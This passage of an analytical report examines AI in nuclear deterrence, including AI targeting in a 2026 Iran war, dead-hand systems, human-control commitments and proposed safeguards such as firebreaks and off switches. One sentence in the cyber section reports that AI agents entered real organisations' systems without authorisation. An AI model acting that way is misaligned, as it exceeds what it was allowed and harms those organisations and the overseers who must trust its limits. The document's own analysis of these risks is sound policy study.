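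To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy almost every launcher at nearly the same time. If a country has 100 launchers and the attacker has an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each one, it would destroy all 100 less than 1 percent of the time. With a 99 percent chance per launcher, it would succeed 37 percent of the time, and with a 99.9 percent chance, 90 percent of the time. But the threatened government does not know how likely the attacker is to destroy each launcher, so it may come to fear a disarming attack long before one could succeed.

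In 2017 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that better sensors and computers were making hidden nuclear forces much easier to find. Governments keep secret the tests that could settle the question, so published work relies mainly on modelling and past wars. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile launchers for weeks, and a later US Air Force study could not confirm that they had destroyed any.

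### What AI did in the war with Iran

Military officials have confirmed that AI helped to sort intelligence during the Iran campaign. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said in March that AI tools let his forces sift vast amounts of data in seconds (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). His spokesman told Manson (2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*) that AI initially screens data and picks out points of interest but does not make targeting decisions, and declined to name the tools.

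Much of the detail comes from anonymous sources, who told Manson that the tools included Palantir's Maven Smart System and that Maven used Anthropic's Claude. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), relaying the Washington Post, reports that during planning for the war, the system proposed hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, publicly explained that Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications on one screen, where a commander can choose a target and a weapon. Staff previously moved this information between eight or nine systems. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000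 people from the 2003 Iraq invasion.

CSIS also says that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before. It gives no calculation for this figure, and the number of strikes on the first day of a planned war is a poor measure of how quickly software finds targets. Militaries usually prepare their opening target lists well in advance, and that number also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available.

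Israeli missiles killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day of the war, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Maven helped with the strikes in which he was killed. But none of the on-the-record statements above links AI to his death, so the claim that AI can find a hidden national leader remains unproven.

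AI's role in the war's worst known targeting error is also unclear. On 28 February, an American cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab, killing more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare attributes the error to intelligence maps that still showed the school as part of a military base, and writes that the site was on an AI-generated target list. Officials told the New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Both could have contributed, since software that ranks targets will quickly pass on an old mistake if nobody checks it.

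### The launchers Iran kept

Iran's missile force is a useful test of detection because the United States and Israel bombed it for more than five weeks while largely controlling the air. According to the White House, American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets by 8 April.

Early estimates of Iran's surviving missile launchers conflicted. In early April, ynet's *US intelligence* reported that American agencies thought about half of Iran's launchers were intact, while Israeli officials thought about 25 percent were operational, not counting buried ones. A month later, an American official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Iran still had about 75 percent of its prewar mobile launchers. The Irish Times' *US intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026) reported that classified assessments put the figure at about 70 percent and found that Iran had regained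 access to roughly 90 percent of its underground missile sites.

The later figures may be higher because Iran repaired launchers and dug others out during the ceasefire, or because the agencies counted different things. Ben Ari (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal in a Hebrew report for ynet, wrote that American officials still thought in November that Iran had at least half of its prewar stock of missiles, as opposed to launchers.

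Iran mostly used old countermeasures. Its crews moved after firing, which made the launchers hard to track, according to sources quoted by the news station KQ2. i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes* adds that dummy sites probably drew many of the strikes and that crews sometimes repaired damaged launchers within hours. Decoys may also work well against image-recognition software if they resemble the launcher images it was trained on.

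These results suggest that AI has not yet made mobile missiles easy to find. A nuclear-armed opponent's launchers would be even harder to destroy in time, because the attacker would have minutes rather than weeks. Russia and China also have much stronger air defences. But a nuclear explosion can destroy a truck a few kilometres away, so an attacker using nuclear weapons would not need to know a launcher's exact position. It is also unclear how much the hunt relied on AI, or how many launchers the United States would have found without it.

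### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks most light and radio waves, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound, but missile submarines are very quiet. AI could help navies find them by recognising faint traces in data from many underwater sensors and satellites.

The two former officials on ChinaTalk disagreed about how soon this might happen, and neither cited measurements. McGuire was "profoundly worried" and said planners could not count on hiding such large vessels over the next five to ten years. Vaddi did not think transparent oceans were close and expected navies to use AI to hide submarines as well as to find them. But he also said even a 10 percent increase in the risk to submarines might change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces.

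A similar risk would matter more to a country with fewer submarines. If an opponent has a 10 percent chance of tracking each submarine at any moment, and those chances are independent, its chance of tracking all eight submarines in a larger fleet at once is one in 100 million. Britain and France may each have only one missile submarine on patrol, so the chance of an opponent tracking their whole force at sea could be 10 percent. Assuming independence favors the larger fleet, however, because a new kind of sensor that found one submarine would probably find others of the same design.

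Agreements to protect submarines would be difficult. Vaddi noted that the United States wants its opponents to have stable second-strike forces in peacetime but would want to be able to find them in a nuclear war. It is therefore unlikely to give up research that might help it find them.

### Attacks before launch

The Pentagon uses the term "left of launch" for stopping an enemy missile before it takes off, because these actions sit to the left of the launch on a timeline. Methods include cyberattacks, sabotage and air strikes on launchers. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the phrase to a 2014 memo between the heads of the US Army and Navy, who wanted new ways to defend against missiles. According to the article, the approach weakened North Korea's missile programme while Barack Obama was president, although outsiders cannot easily tell a sabotaged test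 from an ordinary failure.

The Trump administration's 2019 Missile Defense Review included strikes on enemy missiles before launch in missile defence, alongside interceptors and stronger protection for likely targets. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that this amounted to a first-strike capability. Planners in Moscow or Beijing would have to consider what the same weapons and sensors could do in a surprise attack, even if the United States called their purpose defensive.

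AI makes such attacks more tempting if it seems to predict when an enemy is about to fire. The New Republic reports that software from Rhombus Power, which has a $200 million US Air Force contract, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023. Of these, 25,000 (78 percent) were correct, which leaves about 19 wrong predictions a day. Even a higher score would be weak evidence that the software could predict a nuclear launch, because an average over thousands of ordinary events does not show how well a system predicts something that has never happened. Rhombus says its software has also calmed a crisis, by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not a nuclear preparation.

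The New Republic argues that the AI used in Iran is now coming to the American nuclear arsenal, but it infers this from contracts and statements by commanders. The defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks in 2026 that nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Even if they are right, the danger to other countries' nuclear forces remains, because the United States could use AI to find and attack those forces with conventional weapons without putting AI in its own nuclear command.

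### How fast strikes could hit the wrong thing

Inadvertent escalation could begin in a conventional war if one side bombed a radar, bunker or missile unit without knowing that its opponent's nuclear forces depended on it. Kimball (2026) warns in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that such attacks could prompt nuclear retaliation, and cites India's 2025 strikes on Pakistan as an example of an attack on nuclear-related infrastructure. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons.

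AI could increase this danger without making any single decision worse. Suppose one target in 10,000 is a nuclear-related site that planners have failed to recognise. A campaign against 1,300 targets would have a 12 percent chance of hitting at least one such site, while a campaign against 13,000, about the number in Iran, would have a 73 percent chance. To keep the chance at 12 percent, planners would have to make this error one-tenth as often while working much faster.

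Speed also leaves diplomats less time. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, and a government under such an attack has to guess the attacker's intentions before the attacker can explain them. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Commanders who expect a fast campaign to end the war may give too little thought to how the other side will interpret it.

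### Intruders in shared networks

Cyberattacks are especially easy to misread. An intruder who wants to read messages needs much the same access as one who wants to block them, so a government that finds malicious software in its nuclear command system may not be able to tell spying from preparation for an attack. The risk is greater when one network carries both conventional and nuclear messages, because an attacker might interfere with the nuclear ones without knowing it.

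The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider and two colleagues ran wargames with officers, officials and academics to study the temptation to use such access. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that many teams that could exploit a weakness in the opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the teams with this advantage launched a nuclear attack. The players faced no real consequences, but their choices give states reason to fear such an intrusion by an opponent.

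AI can help both attackers and defenders find weaknesses in software. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had entered real organisations' systems without authorisation, so a government that discovers an intruder cannot assume a person intended the break-in.

Weaker states can use these tools too. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that an Iran-linked user had tried to use Claude to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026).

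### Fabricated video

A convincing fake video could show a president announcing an attack, or troops moving missiles out of their bases. It would probably have little influence after warning centers reported a launch, because the conference that follows relies on sensors and lasts only minutes. It could do more harm in the days before such a report, because officers who believed the video might take the next ambiguous radar signal more seriously, as they might after a false intelligence report.

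Simple fakes have already misled people close to nuclear decisions. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded to a false news story about an Israeli nuclear threat by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The story was only text, and Israel's defence ministry soon denied it. In June 2023 hackers broadcast a fake address on stations near the Ukrainian border in which Putin appeared to declare martial law and a general mobilisation. The Kremlin said the same day that the address was fake.

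Both cases ended harmlessly because someone could check and correct the story in time. McGuire thinks AI may help with this, since it can detect fakes as well as make them, and he doubts that nuclear decisions face a unique problem. He may be right about ordinary misinformation, but in a nuclear crisis each government has reasons to lie, so an official denial may not reassure anyone.

### How threatened governments respond

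Governments have changed their nuclear arrangements because they feared a disarming attack. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union built a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, analysts fed it selected data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression. This contributed to a Soviet decision in 1983 to put some nuclear forces on higher readiness during the NATO exercise Able Archer. Historians disagree about how close the episode came to war.

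American presidents from Dwight Eisenhower to Ronald Reagan also delegated authority to commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances, partly so that killing the president would not prevent retaliation. Iran did something similar with conventional forces. The Spokesman-Review's *Iran has limited the impact of US strikes, intelligence says* reports that Iran planned replacements for senior commanders and spread decision-making across its provinces after its 12-day war with Israel in 2025. This reduced the disruption when attackers killed its leaders in 2026. In a nuclear-armed state, such a plan could give many more people the power to start a nuclear war.

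A government that fears for its forces can also respond without loosening control over them, by building more launchers, moving them more often, buying decoys or protecting its communications. These measures take years, so they are most useful against a slow improvement in an opponent's sensors. During a crisis, a government that suddenly believes its forces are exposed can raise the alert or delegate authority within hours. Even a false boast can create that belief. In April 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Iran's leaders that the United States knew which military assets they were moving and where, although American intelligence agencies had estimated earlier that month that about half of Iran's launchers were intact.

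### How Perimeter works

A dead hand is a system that can launch nuclear weapons, or pass on the authority to launch them, after an attack has destroyed the leadership. The Soviet Union built the best-known example, Perimeter, in the 1980s. According to *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019), Soviet leaders were supposed to switch it on only if they feared losing control of their nuclear forces.

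Once active, Perimeter used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether its communications link to the leadership still worked. If the link had failed, the leaders were presumed dead and launch authority passed to an officer in a protected bunker. The officer could then fire rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles. David Hoffman writes in *The Dead Hand* that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version, without the officer, but did not build it.

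A false radar warning would not be enough to trigger the system, because its sensors look for explosions that have already happened. But a modern conventional attack could kill the leaders and cut the communications link on its first day, leaving only the explosion sensors and the officer to prevent a mistaken launch. The officer, isolated in a bunker, might have nobody to consult.

Viktor Yesin, a former senior commander of Russia's missile forces, has said that Perimeter still works and that Russia has improved it. Outsiders do not know whether it now uses AI, when it is switched on, or how much freedom the officer has to refuse.

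### The case for a dead hand

A dead hand could make war less likely by allowing a leader to wait. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command systems, argued that a leader who received a doubtful warning could switch on Perimeter, the Soviet dead hand, instead of firing at once. Retaliation would then follow a real attack even if the leader died, but a false warning would not lead to a launch.

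Let *a* be the chance that a warning is real and *s* the chance that the country could still retaliate after waiting. Let *R* be the harm, in the leader's eyes, of losing the ability to retaliate, and *W* the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Waiting is the better choice when

(1 − *a*) × *W* > *a* × (1 − *s*) × *R*.

Suppose the leader is 99 percent sure that the attack is real. If the country has a 50 percent chance of being able to retaliate later, waiting makes sense only if the leader considers a mistaken war about 50 times as bad as losing the ability to retaliate. If a dead hand raises that chance to 99 percent, waiting makes sense even if the leader considers the two about equally bad. The inequality leaves out any benefit from destroying enemy missiles still on the ground, which would favour firing early.

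This argument is serious and may explain why Soviet leaders wanted Perimeter even though they did not announce it. A secret system could reassure Soviet leaders, though it could not deter an enemy who had never heard of it. However, the argument works only if leaders trust the system and the system adds little risk of its own. A leader would switch it on during a crisis, when false signals and broken communications are most dangerous. Reliable communication with submarines that an enemy cannot find would also raise *s*, without handing any decision to a machine.

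McGuire thinks Russian leaders built an automated system because they did not trust their people to carry out a launch order, especially after an attack that killed the leadership. He sees little benefit in American leaders automating the decision, because they are more confident that officers will obey and have planned for the president's death.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who made the best-known case for an American automated retaliation system, worried that new weapons were leaving presidents too little time to respond. They cited an estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might arrive without warning and destroy the command system before the president could act.

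They considered several alternatives to automation. The United States could build missiles that would survive a first strike, for example by putting them on trucks and trains. It could attack first when intelligence showed an enemy was about to strike, an idea they called "antithetical to American values" but did not rule out. Or it could place its own fast weapons near its opponents' borders, hoping the shared danger would bring those governments to negotiate.

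Lowther and McGiffin's automated option would have the president decide in advance how to respond to different kinds of attack. An AI system would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the launch. They acknowledged that AI often fails and that no country can train a system on repeated nuclear wars. They said they cared more about drawing attention to the shrinking time for decisions than about which option the government chose. A month later, Luke O’Brien (2019) replied in *Whither Skynet?* that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue".

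The proposal is more dangerous than Perimeter because the system would act on its own assessment of an incoming attack, without waiting for a nuclear explosion or for the leaders to lose contact. The argument that a dead hand lets a leader wait does not apply here. A false alarm could launch the missiles before anyone had time to find the mistake.

The time pressure is also less new than the proposal suggests. Ballistic missiles fly faster than most hypersonic weapons, and during the Cold War a submarine close to the coast could have hit Washington within minutes. Stealthy missiles are a more convincing worry, but an AI system cannot respond to an attack that its sensors do not detect. If the main fear is that the president will die before giving an order, better communications with submarines and a clear line of succession address it more directly than automated retaliation does.

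### Threatening automatic nuclear use

A government might also automate the use of nuclear weapons to frighten an opponent. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can win, because only the other driver can still avoid a crash. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested whether handing a nuclear decision to a computer has a similar effect.

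Three survey experiments in Britain included 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024 and 117 members of Parliament in October 2024. All participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. At first Putin only warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. He then threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one version of this threat, Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. Members of the public read one version, and members of Parliament read both.

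In the first experiment, an explicit nuclear threat of either kind raised the share of participants who thought nuclear use likely from 35 to 56 percent and cut support for using missiles or aircraft from 54 to 45 percent. When the AI system would decide, rather than Putin, participants put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher on average and thought an accidental launch 13 points more likely. Twenty percent strongly opposed defying the threat when the AI system would decide, compared with 11 percent when Putin would.

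The original wording included a sentence emphasising that a computer would make the final decision. When Schwartz and Horowitz removed this sentence from the second experiment, automation still made the threat more believable but no longer made people significantly less willing to defy it.

The results for members of Parliament were more mixed.

| Average answers from 117 members of Parliament | Vague warning | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, AI system decides |
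|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO defies the threat | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to defying the threat (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of an accidental launch | Not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation did not significantly change the politicians' estimates of how likely nuclear use or an accident was, but it made them about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less certain of their estimates when a computer would decide, or may have expected voters to accept retreat more easily. The experiment did not test these explanations.

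The experiments probably overstate the advantage of automating a real threat. Participants read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was switched on, which would be very hard to establish in practice. A government could announce an automatic launch system while secretly keeping a person in control, so an opponent might ignore the threat. If the system really was automatic, the first NATO aircraft over Estonia could start a nuclear war that Putin no longer had the power to stop. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems, but their results suggest why an aggressive leader might want one.

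## Commitments to keep humans in control

Several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in charge of their nuclear weapons. None of these promises is a treaty. Some cover only the decision to use the weapons, while others also cover the work of informing that decision, where militaries expect AI to be most useful.

### What the nine governments have said

| State | Clearest public position | What it leaves open |
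|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom, France | Joint paper, July 2022: human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | Which actions are critical |
| China | Statement with the United States, November 2024: human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning, planning and advice |
| Pakistan | Endorsed a 2024 summit document that includes human control and involvement in nuclear decisions | How Pakistan applies it |
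| Russia | A commander's remark, December 2024: replacing a human is "currently impractical" | Whether this is policy, and for how long |
| India | No official position on AI; a political council must authorise nuclear use | What role software may have before the council decides |
| Israel | None | Everything |
| North Korea | None on AI; its 2022 law calls for an automatic strike if an attack endangers the command system | Whether "automatic" involves a machine |

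The American, British and French promise is the broadest because it includes "informing" nuclear decisions. The three governments made it in a paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) points out that governments have not fully specified which actions must be left to humans. A program that sorts radar signals clearly helps to inform a nuclear decision, but a government could still claim to have kept its promise if an officer glanced at the program's result before passing it on.

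Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the 2024 statement at a meeting in Lima. Their governments published separate accounts instead of signing a joint text. Pakistan's commitment comes from the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding document from a summit on military AI in Seoul. The United States, Britain and France also endorsed the document.

The Russian remark came from Sergei Karakaev, who commands the country's land-based nuclear missiles. He said the AI his forces were introducing, even for routine work, had not yet been fully studied. His objection would therefore weaken as the technology improved. In UN talks on conventional autonomous weapons, Russia has also rejected discussion of how much human involvement is enough. In India, retired military analysts have argued for human oversight of nuclear weapons, but the government has not taken up the idea.

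Some governments without nuclear weapons dislike these promises for a different reason. According to Su and colleagues, officials from non-nuclear states worried in private that including a sentence on human control of nuclear decisions in a 2023 US political declaration on military AI might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. The United States wanted other countries to support the declaration and left the sentence out.

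### An American law and a UN resolution

Congress stated in its annual defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. This is only a statement of policy, so it does not ban or withhold money from any particular system. It also protects the execution of the president's decision more clearly than the information used to make it.

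The UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding resolution on AI in nuclear command in late 2025. Its disarmament committee had approved the text by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it in committee.

A state could vote against the resolution without supporting automated launch. The United States, for example, had already promised human control. The resolution covered the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, including early warning, where nuclear-armed states already use automation and may want to add AI. Russia had also argued that talks on rules for AI were premature while states lacked a common understanding of it. These factors probably explain part of the opposition.

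### What the US–China dialogue has produced

By late November 2026, the dialogue between the United States and China had led to meetings and spoken assurances but no published agreement on AI in nuclear command. The two countries held their first exchange in September during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month.

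In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China were setting up a dialogue on AI, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Nuclear command is unlikely to be the main subject, because the Treasury is speaking for the American side and the first exchange is attached to trade talks.

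Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions and AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026)). In the more general Chinese account, Xi called for cooperation to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

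Bessent's version goes further than the 2024 statement by also covering conventional war. But he did not mention nuclear weapons, and being "involved" in a decision could mean less than controlling it.

Vladimir Putin joined the two presidents in Shenzhen in declaring that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The three promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The declaration's other subjects were UN reform, fuel supplies and international courts, according to Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026). Russia therefore left the summit without a formal commitment to human control over nuclear decisions.

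### What a human in the loop secures

With a human in the loop, a machine cannot act until a person approves. With a human *on* the loop, a weaker arrangement, the machine can act unless a person stops it. Keeping a human in the loop for nuclear launches would rule out a computer that fires on its own assessment, such as the American dead hand that Lowther and McGiffin proposed. This would protect against false alarms, because at least one person would have to believe a false alarm before it could start a war.

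A person can approve a launch without knowing whether the attack is real. Suppose that software merges the sensor data, reports a 97 percent chance of an attack and lists three responses. The president picks one and reads out the code. A human has made the decision, as the Biden–Xi statement requires, but the software has shaped the president's beliefs and options. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams doubts that human control means much if leaders rely on AI assessments or need AI to keep up with fast-moving events.

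Automation bias makes this problem worse, because a person who is fully in the loop may still approve a wrong recommendation.

The debate on conventional autonomous weapons offers a more demanding standard. According to a 2024 UN report, states think people need enough information about a weapon and its surroundings, and the ability to limit its targets, change its mission and switch it off. Nobody can switch off or recall a ballistic missile after launch, so meaningful control has to come before launch, and it depends on at least four conditions.

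During its May 2025 conflict with Pakistan, India fired a BrahMos cruise missile at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centers. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that his country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. A person can press a button in that time but can hardly check anything. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a roundtable at which one panelist argued that slow human diplomacy is useful in a crisis because the delay encourages restraint.

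The person deciding needs at least one source of information that has not passed through the same software as the rest, and someone who can interpret it. Officers had this in 1979, when some command posts received data directly from the sensors.

Officers need to train with software that makes mistakes as well as software that works. They may also need a new kind of screening. In a paper for the roundtable, the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda proposed widening the Personnel Reliability Program, which vets Americans with nuclear duties, to deal with the spread of AI into nuclear command. He cited reports of people whose behaviour changed after they interacted with AI systems.

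Officers who fear punishment for questioning an automated warning will tend to accept it. Stanislav Petrov said that after he correctly reported a false alarm in 1983, his superiors reprimanded him for not filling in his logbook. Protecting officers who question a warning would not give them a new right to refuse a president's order, which is a separate legal matter.

### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is an independent, periodic examination of how a country's nuclear systems might lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States carried one out in 2022. An earlier American review, led by the former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick in the early 1990s, prompted the navy to add coded locks to its missile submarines.

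A good review might have prevented the false alarms of June 1980, because a reviewer could have noticed the risky format of NORAD's line-check messages before a chip failed. Faults in machine-learning software are harder to find by reading its design, because its behaviour comes from training. The Nuclear Threat Initiative adds that past reviews may have assumed that systems behave largely as designed and that testers can adequately check them, and that both assumptions may be wrong for AI.

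Each government can conduct a review without waiting for its rivals. The main drawbacks are that other countries cannot see the results, so a review does little to reassure them, and that its findings may be out of date as soon as somebody updates the software. Su and colleagues recommend that future reviews cover technical failures of AI models and threats to information security.

### Banning particular uses

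Launch is the easiest function to bar from automation. In 2023 members of Congress introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have prohibited the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system. It did not become law. Such a ban would barely constrain the military, since American commanders say they want a human to decide, but it would bind future administrations more firmly than a policy statement.

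Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapons. They think none is in service yet, though Russia is reportedly developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. A ban limited to nuclear systems would be easy to evade, because some drones and missiles can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and a government could call them conventional. The ban might therefore have to cover every vehicle able to carry a nuclear weapon, which militaries would resist much more strongly.

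Neither ban would stop software from misreading a radar signal or recommending a strike. A ban on using AI to interpret warning data or recommend strikes would be more useful but harder to define, since warning systems have used some form of automation for decades. States could regulate conduct instead of technology. In 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft without limiting what either side could build.

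A similar agreement could forbid attacks on early-warning radars, regardless of what software guides the weapon. Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning sites in 2024 and 2025. Violations would be fairly easy to see, but the agreement would do little to protect the radars if countries under attack, such as Ukraine, did not accept it.

### Firebreaks and off switches

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a "firebreak", like the cleared strip of land that stops a forest fire from spreading, to keep software approved for one job from being used for a more dangerous one. For instance, a program that sorts satellite images could not start ranking nuclear targets without a new review, new tests and new authorisation.

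Software does drift in this way. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to identify objects in drone video, and by 2026 its successor was helping commanders choose targets and weapons in Iran. Each new use can seem reasonable to the staff who request it. A written rule might not stop them in a war, so engineers could automate part of the firebreak by blocking the connection between an image program and the planning network. Staff could still copy the results across by hand, but only deliberately.

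Another safeguard is an automatic off switch, an idea Su and colleagues take from a 2024 commitment by technology companies to deal with AI models whose risks proved intolerable. Shutting down a planning tool in peacetime would do little harm, but shutting down a warning program during an alarm might leave officers without the display they trained on. An enemy who learned how to trigger the switch could also do so just before attacking. The switch would be safe only if crews regularly practised working without the software.

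### Testing software and people together

Ordinary software standards may be a poor guide to AI in nuclear systems. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable described current models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at others. They wanted separate tests for each use, covering false alarms, deliberate manipulation and changes in performance over time. They also wanted testers to evaluate people and software together.

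Testing the team is in some ways easier than proving that a warning program rarely gives false alarms, which could take decades. Testers could give officers wrong assessments during exercises and count how many they caught. If a crew caught 59 errors out of 59, testers could be 95 percent confident that it would catch at least 95 percent of similar errors. Showing a 99 percent catch rate with the same confidence would take 299 exercises without a miss.

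These figures apply to a real crisis only if the exercises resemble one, which is doubtful. Officers who know that the software may be wrong that day will look harder for mistakes. Testers would also have to use equipment disconnected from the live system to avoid repeating the 1979 false alarm.

### Reporting incidents to an opponent

An incident channel lets one government warn another that something has gone wrong before the other draws its own conclusions. In a similar agreement in 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once if their missile-warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. China is not a party to that agreement.

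Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the new US–China channel can work, each government would have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on which incidents to pass on. He expects one trigger for a report to be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. The Brookings scholar Melanie Sisson said that if an incident affected nuclear command, the news should reach both leaders quickly.

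A channel would probably be most useful for this kind of intrusion. The country that was attacked may discover the intrusion anyway, so the other government has a reason to explain first that it did not order the attack. The explanation could be a lie, but technical details that the victim can check would make it more believable. Governments have much less reason to report a fault in their own warning software, because an opponent could exploit it.

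### Checking another country's software

Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could visit a base, choose a missile and count the warheads on it. They could not have checked a promise about software this way, because a forbidden program can fit on a small drive, and staff can delete it before an inspection and reinstall it afterwards. Inspectors who were shown how a nuclear command system works would also learn how to attack it.

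Cryptography could partly help verify these commitments. A government could give its opponent a digital fingerprint of an approved program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could later compare it with the fingerprint of the installed copy. A match would show that the file was unchanged, but not how the program behaves in every situation or whether another computer was doing the forbidden work. Inspectors could instead check physical controls, such as keys that two people must turn, though they might miss an electronic bypass.

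Governments have more reason to cheat on some commitments than on others. A government that secretly automated its launch decision would risk an accidental war without deterring anyone, because its opponents would not know about the system. Secretly using AI to track an opponent's submarines, however, could give it a large military advantage. Promises to keep humans in control of launch may therefore survive without inspections, but limits on using AI to find nuclear forces probably would not.

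A promise may affect the government that makes it even if no other country can verify it. Officers can cite it when a contractor proposes a faster system, and legislators can ask whether a budget request is consistent with it. The analysts Saltini and Pan, quoted by Su and colleagues, consider these commitments "little more than an illusion of safety" if there is no such follow-up.

### What broad restrictions would give up

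A ban on all AI in nuclear systems would also exclude uses that could make an accident less likely. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable thought AI could help predict equipment failures, find weaknesses that hackers might use and check compliance with agreements. They favoured starting with such limited jobs, where the benefits are clearer and people can more easily contain a mistake. Some found the division between "pro-AI" and "anti-AI" views unhelpful.

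A general ban would also come late. In March 2026 the head of STRATCOM said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Removing the tools could cause new problems if staff were no longer used to working without them.

This is a good argument against a general ban but a weak one against a ban on automated launch, since that ban would still allow AI to be used for maintenance and network security. Early warning is the difficult case because the same software could prevent routine false alarms but make a rare error more convincing.

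Whether AI helps there also depends on who uses the time it saves. If AI cut the four-minute assessment in Blair's timeline to one minute and nothing else changed, the president would have about ten minutes to decide rather than seven. But the military could instead use those three minutes to launch earlier, so that fewer missiles were at risk in their silos, which would leave the president with no more time than before.

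## How unreliable leaders and AI systems compound each other's risks

Keeping a human in control of nuclear weapons protects against a machine's mistakes only if that human is reliable. The Georgetown Journal of International Affairs credits past restraint to leaders who stayed calm, but adds that minds are sometimes deceived. A leader who is ill, furious or exhausted may not notice that an assessment is wrong, and AI may now have produced part of that assessment.

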